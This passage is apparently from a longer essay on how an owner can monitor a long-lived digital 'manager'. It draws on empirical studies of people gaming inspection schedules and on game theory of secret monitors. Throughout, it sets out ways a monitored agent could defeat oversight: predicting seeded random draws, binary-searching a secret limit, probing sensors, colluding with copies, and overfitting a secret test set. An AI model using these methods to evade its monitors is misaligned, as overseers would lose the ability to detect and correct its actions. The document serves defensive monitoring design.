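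The owner can't solve this just by making penalties harsher. Some innocent managers would be punished after false alarms, and a penalty such as erasure would be monstrous for almost any offence at an order desk. It is also hard to know what someone else stands to gain. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes security policies that are both random and announced, but says they are hard to apply because little is known about how attackers value the possible outcomes. If the manager's gain is three times what the owner assumed, the threshold rises from 5 percent to nearly 14, so a designer should allow a wide margin.

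Random inspection also fails if the manager can predict the draws. If a monitor inspects 5 percent of acts, it protects only those 5 percent, because the manager can save any violation for the others. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value, so a monitor that is restored to a saved state may repeat its old draws, and a manager who remembers them could predict the next inspections. The monitor should draw only after the manager can no longer change the act, and it should use a fresh source of randomness that the manager can't see or influence.

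An inspection may also miss a violation. If it finds one with probability *d*, the threshold becomes *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)), so a detection rate of 80 percent raises the required inspection rate from 5 to 6.25 percent. If *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), no inspection rate deters violations. When the gain is 1,000, a reviewer who spots 95 percent of forgeries would fail to deter them even by opening every order.

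Repeating an inspection helps less if it misses the same kinds of fault each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data safeguards each year and finds a fault in a checked safeguard 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding any given fault is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three, if each audit's chance is independent of the others. But suppose the auditor's method always finds four of five equally common kinds of fault in the safeguards it checks, and never finds the fifth. The chance over three audits is then about 63 percent, and more audits can't raise it above 80 percent. A person who has watched the auditor for years may well know which kind the audits miss. The book recommends better detection and targeting over more auditors, and this possibility strengthens the case for better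 detection.

Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verifying agreements, observes that in practice inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases, so most of the problems inspectors find at the plant would probably be honest mistakes. Inspecting 5 percent of acts lets 95 percent of those mistakes through.

### Acts to check every time

Letting most errors through is acceptable if the harm is limited and the owner can repair it. The owner can usually get the money back if the manager pays an invoice twice, but nobody may be able to undo the damage if the manager releases a dangerous part to someone who should never have had it. The deterrence threshold doesn't reflect this difference because it is based on the manager's possible gain and leaves out other people's possible losses. A disastrous act might gain the manager very little and so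 seem to need only a low inspection rate.

A long life makes this omission much worse. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that an irreversible, harmful act succeeds. The chance of at least one success over *T* years is 1 − 0.999<sup>*T*</sup>, which is about 1 percent in ten years, 10 percent in a hundred and 63 percent in a thousand. A hundred copies with independent risks of this size would reach 63 percent in ten years.

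Keeping the yearly risk down to 0.1 percent requires good checking. If somebody tries to obtain a dangerous part once a year, and a reviewer checks every release but misses one attempt in a thousand, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. If the reviewer checked only 98 percent of releases, chosen at random, the yearly risk would be about 2.1 percent, and the cumulative risk would reach 63 percent in under fifty years. Random checks, even at a very high rate, are therefore not enough for acts that nobody can undo.

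Checking every such act is still not enough over an unlimited life, because any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. To keep the total risk low, the yearly risk has to keep falling, fast enough that its sum over all future years stays finite. If it starts at 0.1 percent and halves every ten years, the total never reaches 2 percent. This is hard to achieve because a person who is learning how the monitor works may push the risk up at the same time. An owner who can't achieve it should consider whether the manager needs the power to perform these acts.

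Checking every irreversible act is practical if such acts are rare. If five of the manager's 1,000 daily acts are irreversible, two reviewers can spend an hour each on every one, for a total of ten hours of work a day. An honest manager can know in advance which acts the reviewers will check and need not take the checks as a sign of suspicion.

Drawing up the list takes care, because a harmful act may consist of many harmless-looking ones. In von Stengel's example, no single theft of nuclear material is enough for a bomb. At the plant, a customer might order the components of a forbidden device over several months, so the check should depend on the total the customer has received as well as the latest order.

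Delaying an irreversible act leaves time to stop it. If finished parts stay in a locked store for three days, somebody can still stop the delivery after a supplier's query or a second look at the licence. The delay helps only if relevant news is likely to arrive in that time or somebody uses the time to check. A manager running at a thousand times human speed would also have about eight subjective years to think during those three days.

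Dual approval requires two reviewers to agree before the act goes ahead. If each misses one harmful release in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same release one time in a million. With one attempt a year, the chance that at least one harmful release gets through in a thousand years falls from 63 percent with one reviewer to 0.1 percent with two. But reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If the second reviewer misses a tenth of what the first one misses, one harmful release in ten thousand gets past both, and the thousand-year risk is about 10 percent. A copy of the manager would be a particularly poor second reviewer, since it would probably share the manager's blind spots and perhaps the manager's aims. Agarwal and colleagues also mention that a checker may collude with the one it checks.

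Physical limits on equipment and materials work even when every reviewer has missed the problem. The owner can install machines that can't cut certain materials, or keep only enough of a dangerous material on site for one day's orders. These measures limit the harm from any single failure, but only while they stay in place, so the manager shouldn't be able to order replacement machines or larger stocks without somebody else's approval.

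Using all three safeguards protects much less than it seems to if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose the delay, the second reviewer and the machine's lock each fail once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But if all three rely on the same licence database, and one entry in ten thousand is wrong in a way that lets a harmful order through, such errors alone make a joint failure about a hundred times more likely. The owner would do better to have the second reviewer phone the licensing authority than to add a fourth safeguard that reads the same database.

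## What field studies show when people learn an inspection schedule

Economists have studied polluters, fish vendors and drivers to measure how much people exploit an inspection schedule they have learned. Inspectors' records cover only the inspections, so each study needed another source of information about what happened when no inspector was there, such as satellite images, undercover shoppers or counts of road accidents.

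### A public calendar for air pollution

The US government limits fine particles in the air, which come from sources such as engines and factories. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter permits and its state may lose federal money for roads. State and local agencies measure the particles with filters that technicians collect by hand. In 1993, officials estimated that a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore let hundreds of sites sample only every sixth day, and it published each year's sampling dates at the end of the year before.

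In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where monitors ran every sixth day. The satellite measures how much sunlight airborne particles block over squares 10 kilometres wide, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. Particle levels were 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels stayed flat over the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

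Hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, and Zou's further checks also suggest that the sampling caused the gap. There was no gap at sites that sampled every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the one-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting emissions on sampling days without making up for it later.

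The gap varied a lot around the average. Zou found almost no gap when a county's air had recently been clean, but one of more than 7 percent when the previous month's readings were above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A 7 percent gap means the sampled days understate the true average by about 5.5 percent. If particles at ground level vary in the same proportion as the satellite measure, a county that recorded 14.5 micrograms would really have had about 15.3, which is over the limit.

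It is less clear who was responsible. Factories don't usually see the previous month's readings, so Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Cities can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less, and these were about 10 percent more likely on monitored days, but that amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. The gap also tended to be large in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below capacity and can presumably pause for a day easily. The satellite can't show who made the cuts, because it takes one picture a day, around 10:30 a.m., and can't pick out individual polluters.

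Sampling more often seemed to help. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a different conclusion for 2014 to 2020, using estimates of particle levels that combine satellite data, weather data and ground readings. These estimates were about 9 percent higher when sites that sampled every third day were offline, and about 4 percent higher when daily sites were offline. The result for sites that sampled every sixth day was inconclusive.

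The two studies may disagree partly because they compared different days. Zou compared scheduled sampling days with unscheduled ones, while the Inspector General compared days when the monitors reported with days when they didn't, so breakdowns and skipped days also counted as offline. The Inspector General also excluded sites with a daily monitor from the one-in-three group, and Zou had found signs of a gap at one-in-three sites far from daily monitors. The studies may also disagree because the Inspector General's estimates draw partly on ground monitors, and so may be less reliable on days when the nearest monitor is off.

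The Inspector General also checked sites individually. Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly worse air on average when they were offline. Chance alone would produce about eleven under the usual 5 percent test. Of 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly worse air when offline, and chance would produce about fifteen, so the evidence against individual daily sites is much weaker. Across both groups, adding the gap back in would turn a pass into a fail at 31 sites.

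The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support these findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General. The Inspector General did not accuse any particular site of cheating. In December 2024 the EPA promised to stop posting the calendar. This may help less than it appears to, because state and local agencies still receive the calendar, and anyone who learns one sampling date at a site that samples every sixth day can work out the rest.

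### When the people being monitored run the monitor

The calendar can't explain a gap at sites that take readings every day. Such a gap may instead arise because state and local agencies operate the monitors themselves and can usually miss up to a quarter of the scheduled readings in any three months. In September 2013 officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, and the outage did begin three days before the lanes closed.

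Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether this monitor was off more often when the air was bad. They used the dates of public pollution alerts, which show when local officials expected high pollution. During 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the monitor was about a third less likely to record. They then compared alert days with randomly chosen dates for 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, monitors in counties already over a limit were 64 percent more likely to show this pattern.

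EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for periods of high pollution. The data can't rule out this innocent explanation, but the readings would be too low either way. Auditors are also unlikely to notice the problem by hand. When the EPA audited the San Francisco Bay Area's agency in 2024, it picked about 20 readings to review in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the agency enters about 446,000 particle readings over the three years such an audit covers.

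The Inspector General also describes a company that received readings from the state of Texas every five minutes. According to a news report, the company allegedly used them to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave another of the company's facilities the same access but withdrew it after a similar allegation. At the plant, a manager who saw the monitor's scores live could adjust an order until it passed, so the owner should withhold the score until the order is final. The manager should also have no say in when the monitor goes offline, even for routine updates.

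### Fish vendors who learned in a month

The polluters had a published calendar, but fish vendors in a Chilean trial had to learn the schedule from the inspections themselves. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. Vendors sell it at outdoor markets, and groups of vendors called circuits move between several markets on fixed days of the week.

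*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a September 2015 experiment, run with the national fisheries agency, that randomised inspections across 106 circuits. The plan was to inspect 83 of them, either weekly or more often, and on either fixed or changing weekdays. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent 29 undercover shoppers, who didn't know which markets were in which group. The shoppers made about 900 visits, asked for hake even when none was on display, and found it about three times as often as the inspectors, who reported it at 11 percent of the stalls they checked.

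Inspections reduced the share of stalls that openly sold fresh hake by about 18 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. When hake that vendors hid or passed off as frozen is also counted, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. The type of schedule greatly affected this broader measure. In the table below, each inspected circuit counts once under timing and once under frequency. The visits are averages for the month, weighted by the number of circuits.

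| Policy | Circuits | Visits per circuit | Change in stalls selling any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | 39 | 2.4 | −6 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable days | 44 | 2.7 | −19 points | $4.51 |
| High frequency | 34 | 4.1 | −7 points | $17.79 |
| Low frequency | 49 | 1.4 | −16 points | $4.13 |
| Information campaign only | 14 | none planned | −13 points | $4.98 |

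The difference between predictable and unpredictable days is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between high and low frequency is not (p = 0.28). Even if frequency made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance more than one time in four.

The shoppers' reports also show how vendors adapted. Early in the month, vendors who still sold hake mostly displayed it openly, and the first few inspections persuaded many to stop. Later inspections had less effect, especially on predictable days. In the second half of the month, vendors sold more hake at markets where they had not met an inspector and on weekdays when they had not met one. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the fisheries agency, not the researchers, chose which markets in a circuit to visit.

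Hiding and freezing became more common every week. Some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had caught it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks, and nearly all were after a fourth inspection.

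A similar loophole at the plant might be a rule that repair parts need only a light check. A dishonest manager would label doubtful orders as repairs, and the monitor would report fewer violations even if there were just as many harmful orders. The owner should therefore investigate any sudden growth in a category that the monitor checks lightly, although customers may simply be ordering more repair parts.

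News of the inspections also reached vendors whose markets were not inspected. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4 percent of vendors hid or froze hake, compared with none in markets further away. A few vendors in the uninspected group offered frozen hake in the first week and then stopped, apparently because they realised that inspectors were unlikely to come.

### Why more visits may have done less

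Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the weak result for frequent visits with a model in which every visit teaches the vendor two things. The vendor learns that inspections are more likely than expected, which discourages selling, but also learns where inspectors look and what excuses they accept. Suppose that selling hake brings a gain *v*, hiding it costs *c* and the fine is *F*. If the vendor expects a visit with probability *q*, and hiding defeats a visit with probability *h*, selling hidden fish is worth

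*v* − *c* − *q*(1 − *h*)*F*.

With a gain of 1, a hiding cost of 0.1 and a fine of 18, all close to the values in their simulations, a vendor who expects a visit one day in ten and whose hiding never works would get 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 from selling hidden fish, so the vendor stays honest. If hiding works 70 percent of the time, selling is worth 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, and the vendor sells. Raising the expected visit rate to one in five would lower that to −0.18. More visits raise both the expected visit rate, *q*, and the chance that hiding works, *h*, and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

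In the simulations, hiding reaches half its maximum effectiveness after six visits. That takes about 12 periods if inspectors come in half of all periods, and 20 if they come in three out of ten. Frequent inspections work better at first, then do worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, once vendors have learned to hide. After that they do better again, because infrequently inspected vendors have also learned to hide and face fewer visits.

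This later reversal matters a great deal for a digital person. If holding back inspections helped in Chile, it did so because the ban ended after a month. At the plant, a 5 percent inspection rate gives the manager 50 inspections a day. If six were enough to reveal a loophole, the manager would find it in about three hours, and halving the rate would delay this by only another three. After that, the owner would have fewer inspections for as long as the manager held the job, so it would be better to close the loophole.

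There are also reasons to doubt that learning fully explains the Chilean results. The researchers had not specified their tests of the learning model before the trial. Inspectors made fewer visits than planned, and some visits may have gone unrecorded. They logged no visits to 37 percent of the low-frequency circuits, so the 16-point fall in that group is rather surprising. Sales also fell by 36 points in the uninspected group over the month, so the researchers had to separate the effect of inspections from a much larger general decline.

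The information campaign avoided the problem of hiding because it targeted customers, and vendors gain nothing by hiding fish that customers don't want. The fisheries agency sent letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Sales fell by about 13 percentage points, and the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake where the agency ran only the campaign. Adding the campaign to inspections did not reduce sales any further. The cost estimates are uncertain, but the campaign was at least competitive with inspections and much simpler to run. The Chilean government expanded it the following year.

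In the model, the campaign lowers *v*, the gain from selling. The plant's owner could similarly make violations less profitable, for instance by paying only suppliers whose bank details a second person has confirmed. This check would block payments to unconfirmed accounts even if the manager knew everything about the inspection schedule.

### Moving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh, 2019) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoints at the site that seemed best, while others moved them among three sites. The researchers also varied how often the police set up checkpoints. The checkpoints that moved reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, but the fixed ones had no significant effect.

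This rotation, as the researchers call it, is closer to random inspection than to replacing a monitor with a new one. Drivers face the same police and the same test at every site, and only the location changes from night to night.

The researchers model drivers' learning as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds learns about each one only by playing it. Similarly, a driver learns about a road by taking it, and a drunk driver risks a penalty each time. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak assume more simply that vendors learn from an inspection even if they weren't selling hake that day.

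Suppose a driver knows that the police are out every night and thinks it equally likely that they always stop cars on the main road or choose one of three roads at random each night. If the driver meets them on the main road three nights in a row, the odds are 27 to 1 that the site is fixed, and the other two roads look safe. A single night without police on the main road shows that they choose at random, but knowing this helps the driver little, because each road still has a one-in-three chance of a checkpoint the next night. A sober driver can learn all this without risking a penalty, just as the manager can learn from innocent orders.

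A fixed site can still make sense for a short crackdown, because the police can use the best site and leave before drivers adjust. It can also make sense when there are too few inspectors to deter people everywhere. In the Chilean model, spreading visits evenly works best in the long run only if there are enough visits to deter vendors at every market. Otherwise, it is better to deter vendors at one market and accept that those at the others will sell hake.

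Police want to prevent accidents and deaths, so counting those is a better measure than counting the drivers caught. But these counts alone can't show whether people drank less, stayed at home or found a road without police. Similarly, an owner who sees losses fall after changing the monitor can't tell from that alone whether the manager has become more honest or customers have placed fewer risky orders.

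### What carries over to digital persons

People in the studies exploited the times and places without inspections, and vendors also exploited the excuses that inspectors accepted. This basic pattern should carry over to anyone who can learn and has something to gain. The size of the effects is a much poorer guide to how a digital person would behave, because some differences between the people studied and a digital person would make the effects larger and others would make them smaller.

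The studies probably overstate how well monitoring works. The Chilean vendors had one month to learn the inspection schedule, and even the high-frequency circuits averaged only about four inspections. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008), which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite, describes an earlier programme in India that monitored nurses' attendance. The monitoring worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it was completely ineffective. A digital person could have decades to learn a schedule, with a memory that doesn't fade.

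Coordination was also harder for the people in these studies than it would be for the manager at the plant. Reducing a county's pollution on a sampling day might take dozens of factories and thousands of drivers, most of whom had little reason to care which days were sampled. The manager controls every order and can move one without anyone's cooperation. Copies of the manager could also pool exact records, whereas the vendors presumably relied on gossip.

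Other differences make the studies too pessimistic about digital persons. Nearly all the fish vendors had a reason to break the rule, because about 90 percent of stalls sell hake in an ordinary month and the ban took away a normal part of their income. A digital person may have no wish to cheat. The vendors also risked only two weeks' earnings, and a manager who expects to keep a good job for many years has far more to lose.

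The Chilean inspectors also had weaknesses that a well-designed monitor can avoid. They missed planned visits, failed to find fish behind the counter and accepted a dubious story about freezing. A program can make a separate random draw for every order and apply the same test each time. Its owner can correct a loophole as soon as somebody finds it, whereas the one-in-six calendar stayed public for decades. But a program repeats its mistakes, and the manager can rely on them until the owner notices.

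The studies also report averages over many people, which can mislead an owner who employs only one manager. An average gap of 1.6 percent could mean that every county cut its pollution slightly on sampling days, or that most did nothing and a few cut it a lot. Zou's results are closer to the second case. A single manager might never exploit the schedule or might exploit it at every opportunity, and the owner can't learn much from the average about which to expect. Employing a hundred copies of the manager wouldn't help much, because copies are likely to be far more alike than a hundred fish vendors. If one copy is inclined to exploit the schedule, most of the others probably are too.

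## Keeping parts of the monitor secret, and how long a secret lasts

Polluters and fish vendors exploited what they knew about inspections, so an inspector may want to tell them less. The plant's owner could hide how the monitor chooses orders, which patterns it looks for, or which of its tools work. Before relying on any of these secrets, the owner needs to know how much it helps and how many times the monitor can respond before the manager works it out.

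### The design and the key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key needs to be secret. The key is a small piece of information that the users can easily change. At the plant, the system would include the monitor's code, its list of checks and its inspection rates, and the key might be the random draws that select orders, or a set of old orders that the owner uses as test cases.

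The main argument for keeping only the key secret is that the owner can recover from a leak. Replacing a leaked key may take a minute, but replacing a leaked design means building a new monitor. Over several decades, dozens of programmers, reviewers and auditors will learn the design, and the owner can't count on all of them to keep it secret. An open design also lets outsiders look for mistakes.

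There is a case for hiding the design as well. Good ciphers stay secure after their designs are published because they have no known gaps, but most monitors have some. A manager who could read the code would see, for example, that repair parts get only a light check. Hiding the code delays that discovery, which is useful as long as nobody relies on the delay. A sensible owner would first build a monitor that still works when the manager knows the design, and only then decide how much of it to publish.

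The key also has to be hard to find. Suppose the monitor holds every payment above a secret limit, which could be any of about a million amounts. Each payment shows whether the limit is above or below that amount, so a manager who halves the remaining range each time finds the limit in 20 payments. A modern cipher key has at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

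*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a way for a program with very little memory to estimate how much a long list of numbers has changed. The program gives each item a secret random sign, plus or minus, adds up the changes with those signs, and squares the total. On average, the result equals the sum of the squared changes. If 100 stock levels at the plant each move by one unit, the right answer is 100. A manager who knew the signs could choose which levels to raise and which to lower so that the program reported 10,000, or so that the changes cancelled and it reported zero. The method can be public as long as the signs stay secret. But hiding the signs only works for a time, because someone who sees enough of the program's estimates can choose later changes that mislead it.

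### Using a secret gives it away

Fresh random draws work very well as a key because nobody can use past draws to predict the next one. Most other secrets stay the same from day to day, so each use may reveal something that still matters later. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in repeated games where only one side knows which game they are playing. A basic example in Renault's (2008) survey, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, can be told as a story about two sensors.

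Suppose goods leave the plant through two channels, A and B, each with a sensor. One sensor is broken, and only the inspector knows which. In each round, a dishonest manager sends a forbidden item through one channel while the inspector watches one sensor. The inspector catches the item only by watching the channel the manager uses, and only if that sensor works. Afterwards the manager learns which channel the inspector watched, but not whether the inspector caught the item. At first, the manager thinks each sensor is equally likely to be the broken one. A catch counts as 1 in the table below.

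| | A works, manager uses A | A works, manager uses B | B works, manager uses A | B works, manager uses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector watches A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector watches B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, the inspector should watch the working sensor. The manager has to guess which one works, so the chance of a catch is 1/2. But an inspector who does this every round shows the manager in the first round which sensor works. The manager then uses the other channel from then on, and the inspector catches nothing more.

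The inspector can instead ignore the secret and toss a coin each round to decide which channel to watch. Whichever channel the manager uses, its sensor works with probability 1/2 and the inspector is watching it with probability 1/2, so the chance of a catch is 1/4. The inspector's choices reveal nothing about which sensor works, so the inspector can continue forever. Aumann and Maschler's theorem implies that no strategy does better in the long run, so an inspector who knows which sensor works catches the manager no more often, on average, than one who doesn't.

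In a short game, the inspector should save the secret for the end. Over two rounds, the inspector does best by tossing a coin to choose a sensor in the first and watching the working sensor in the second, for an average of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8 per round. An owner with a valuable secret should likewise keep it for an occasion that matters more than all the later ones.

Even the figure of 1/4 depends on the manager not finding out about catches. If the monitor blocks each item it catches, the manager learns from a single catch on channel A that A's sensor works. The manager then moves to B for good, and the long-run average falls to zero. The owner of a real plant would therefore do worse than the theorem implies unless catches can stay hidden for a long time.

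### How quickly the advantage shrinks

The theorem also limits how much the secret can add over a limited number of rounds. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives the limit as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, *N*. For the two sensors, a proof by Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, gives a constant of 1, so

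average catch rate ≤ 1/4 + 1/√*N*.

In each round, the inspector can gain from the secret only by using it to choose which channel to watch, and this shifts the manager's belief about the sensors. The expected gain in a round is at most the expected size of that shift, summed over the two possible states.

The second step uses the fact that a Bayesian expects their belief to stay the same, on average, after the next piece of evidence, since otherwise they would already have changed it. The expected squares of all the shifts in belief therefore can't add up to more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. At even odds, this limit is 1/4.

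Finally, if the squares of *N* shifts add up to 1/4, the shifts add up to at most √*N*/2, and they reach that maximum when they are all the same size. The probabilities for A and B both shift, so the total is at most √*N*, and dividing by *N* gives the bound.

Over 1,000 rounds, the secret can therefore add at most 3.2 percentage points to the average catch rate of 25 percent, and over 365,000 rounds at most 0.17 points. Halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. The manager learns just as much by watching the inspector on days when every shipment is innocent, so the secret can lose its value before the manager has broken any rule.

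### Which secrets are worth hiding

The best use of a secret depends on what the manager could do with it. Let *p* be the probability that the manager gives to sensor A working, and let *u*(*p*) be the catch rate for an inspector who ignores the secret. If the inspector watches A with probability *x*, the chance of a catch is *px* when the manager uses A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) when the manager uses B. The inspector should make these equal, which requires *x* = 1 − *p* and gives

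*u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*).

At even odds, the catch rate *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Suppose the inspector drops a hint that moves the manager's belief to either 80 or 20 percent. The catch rate then falls to 0.16 in both cases. Any hint that moves the manager's belief lowers the catch rate on average, because the graph of *p*(1 − *p*) is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never rises above the graph.

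For other secrets the graph may sag in places, so a line joining two of its points can pass above it. The concavification of *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*, like a string stretched tightly over the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is the height of this string at the manager's starting belief. The informed player should reveal nothing if the string touches the graph there, and otherwise should first give a hint that moves the belief to one end or the other of that straight stretch of string.

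In one of Tomala's examples, the graph is convex throughout. The equivalent at the plant is that one of two reviewers can recognise forgeries and only the owner knows which. Assigning that reviewer catches every forgery, whatever the manager does. The owner should use this secret at once, even if others learn it, because doing so doubles the catch rate from 1/2 to 1.

Renault also gives an example between these extremes. Telling the opponent everything or nothing has a long-run value of 0, but giving a misleading hint has a value of 1. The informed player chooses one of two actions at the start, with a 3/4 probability of choosing the one that suits the true state, and repeats it forever. The opponent becomes 75 percent confident in one state and never learns more.

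A useful test for the owner is whether the manager could avoid detection by knowing the secret. If knowing it wouldn't help the manager, as with the better reviewer, the owner loses nothing by using it. If it would help, as with the broken sensor, the owner can expect little benefit from the secret over a long period and would do better to repair the sensor.

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of this theory to players who care about something other than an average. They show that the informed player can still guarantee the height of the string, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Their result covers goals that depend only on the game's long-run course, so changing a finite number of rounds makes no difference. This excludes discounted payoffs and the goal of an owner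 who wants to prevent a single disaster.

### What a long-lived opponent can do that a short-lived one can't

Waizmann separates the effect of a long life from the effect of a long record. He replaces the single uninformed player with a series of players who each stay for one round and care only about that round. If everyone can see all past actions, the inspector still averages 1/4, because each newcomer can read the whole history. So replacing the manager every day wouldn't protect a secret if each new manager inherited a complete log.

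The difference appears when the manager has to give up some payoff to learn. In another of Waizmann's examples, the manager normally can't see which channel the inspector watched, but can find out by making a move that lowers the manager's payoff by 2, twice as much as being caught does. A manager who stays for one round will never make this move, because only later managers would benefit. The inspector can therefore watch the working sensor every time and catch half of the items forever. A patient manager who stays will make the move occasionally, at random, and this is enough to bring the inspector's long-run average back down to 1/4.

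In this example, the secret doubles the catch rate against short-lived managers but adds nothing in the long run against a patient one, who is willing to accept a loss to get information. If the inspector always watched the working sensor, a manager who didn't look would lose an average of 1/2 per round. Looking would mean a one-time loss of 2 but would end these losses, so it would break even after four rounds. Long-lived managers therefore have a reason to probe that short-lived ones lack. Copies of the manager who care about one another would have the same reason, even if each worked for only a day.

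How much the inspector can catch also depends on what newcomers can see of the record. Waizmann describes a case where they can see the signals from earlier rounds but not what their predecessors did to produce them. The inspector can then again catch half of the items. Waizmann credits Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin, who studied the same question in 2000.

### Reputations that wear out

An owner may also keep secret whether he intends to inspect as often as he has announced. As the section on random inspection explained, an owner who trusts the manager to comply is tempted to save money by inspecting less. If the manager can't check the inspection rate directly, the owner might hope to rely on a reputation for strictness.

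*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that such a reputation can't last forever. In its model, a long-lived player is either committed to a fixed way of acting or free to do whatever benefits it most. The other side sees only noisy signals of what this player does. The committed behaviour is not credible if, roughly, a free player would not stick to it against somebody who expects it and responds accordingly. In that case, the other side eventually becomes certain that a free player is free.

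The reputation fails because, while it is strong, skipping one inspection barely weakens it. Suppose a strict owner's monitor flags 2 percent of acts, a lax owner's flags 1 percent, and the manager is 99 percent sure that the owner is strict. One more act without a flag lowers this to 98.99 percent. The owner sees how small the drop is and skips an inspection, then skips more. But the evidence accumulates. If the owner is always lax, the manager will typically be 99 percent sure of it after about 2,900 acts, which takes three days at 1,000 acts a day. An owner who is lax only occasionally will keep the reputation for longer.

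The theorem does not specify when a reputation will stop working, and it can work well for a long time first. Cripps and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a patient player can gain almost the full value of being committed, measured from the start of the game. They proved their main result for a series of short-lived observers and extended it to a long-lived observer under extra conditions, such as the committed player following a rule with a limited number of internal states. A decade of good behaviour under a supposedly strict owner is therefore weak evidence that the owner's reputation will still deter anyone in the next.

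The result depends on the noise. If the manager could see every lapse, one skipped inspection would destroy the reputation, and the owner would have a good reason never to skip any. The owner can come close to making every lapse visible by publishing the random draws after each day's work, with proof that reviewers carried out the inspections. Publishing past draws does not reveal future ones. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty, as a change of owner might.

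### How many answers a secret test can give

In the games so far, the secret was a single fact. Owners often have a larger secret, such as a collection of test cases, and reveal a little of it with each answer. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how many questions can be answered reliably from such a collection when the person asking chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Suppose the owner keeps 1,000 old orders, with the correct decision on each, as a secret test. The manager writes rules for screening new orders, and the monitor reports what percentage of the secret orders each rule gets right. The score is useful as long as it matches how well the rule would do on other orders of the same kind.

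A manager can ruin this test without seeing a single secret order. The manager submits 1,000 worthless rules, each of which accepts or rejects every possible order by a coin toss. Most will score between 47 and 53 percent. The manager keeps the rules that scored above 50, reverses those that scored below, and combines them all by majority vote. The rules now score about 1.3 points above chance on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined rule will score about 79 percent on the secret orders and 50 percent on new ones. If the manager had fixed all the rules in advance, the best of the 1,000 would typically have scored only about 55 percent.

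Adding noise to the scores makes the secret last much longer. If the monitor adds a random error of about 5 points to each score, the manager often keeps a rule that should have been reversed. After 1,000 rules, the combined rule would score about 60 percent on the secret orders instead of 79 percent. The manager would need about 11,000 rules to reach 79 percent. An honest manager can still use the scores to tell good rules from bad ones, but not to tell which of two good rules is slightly better.

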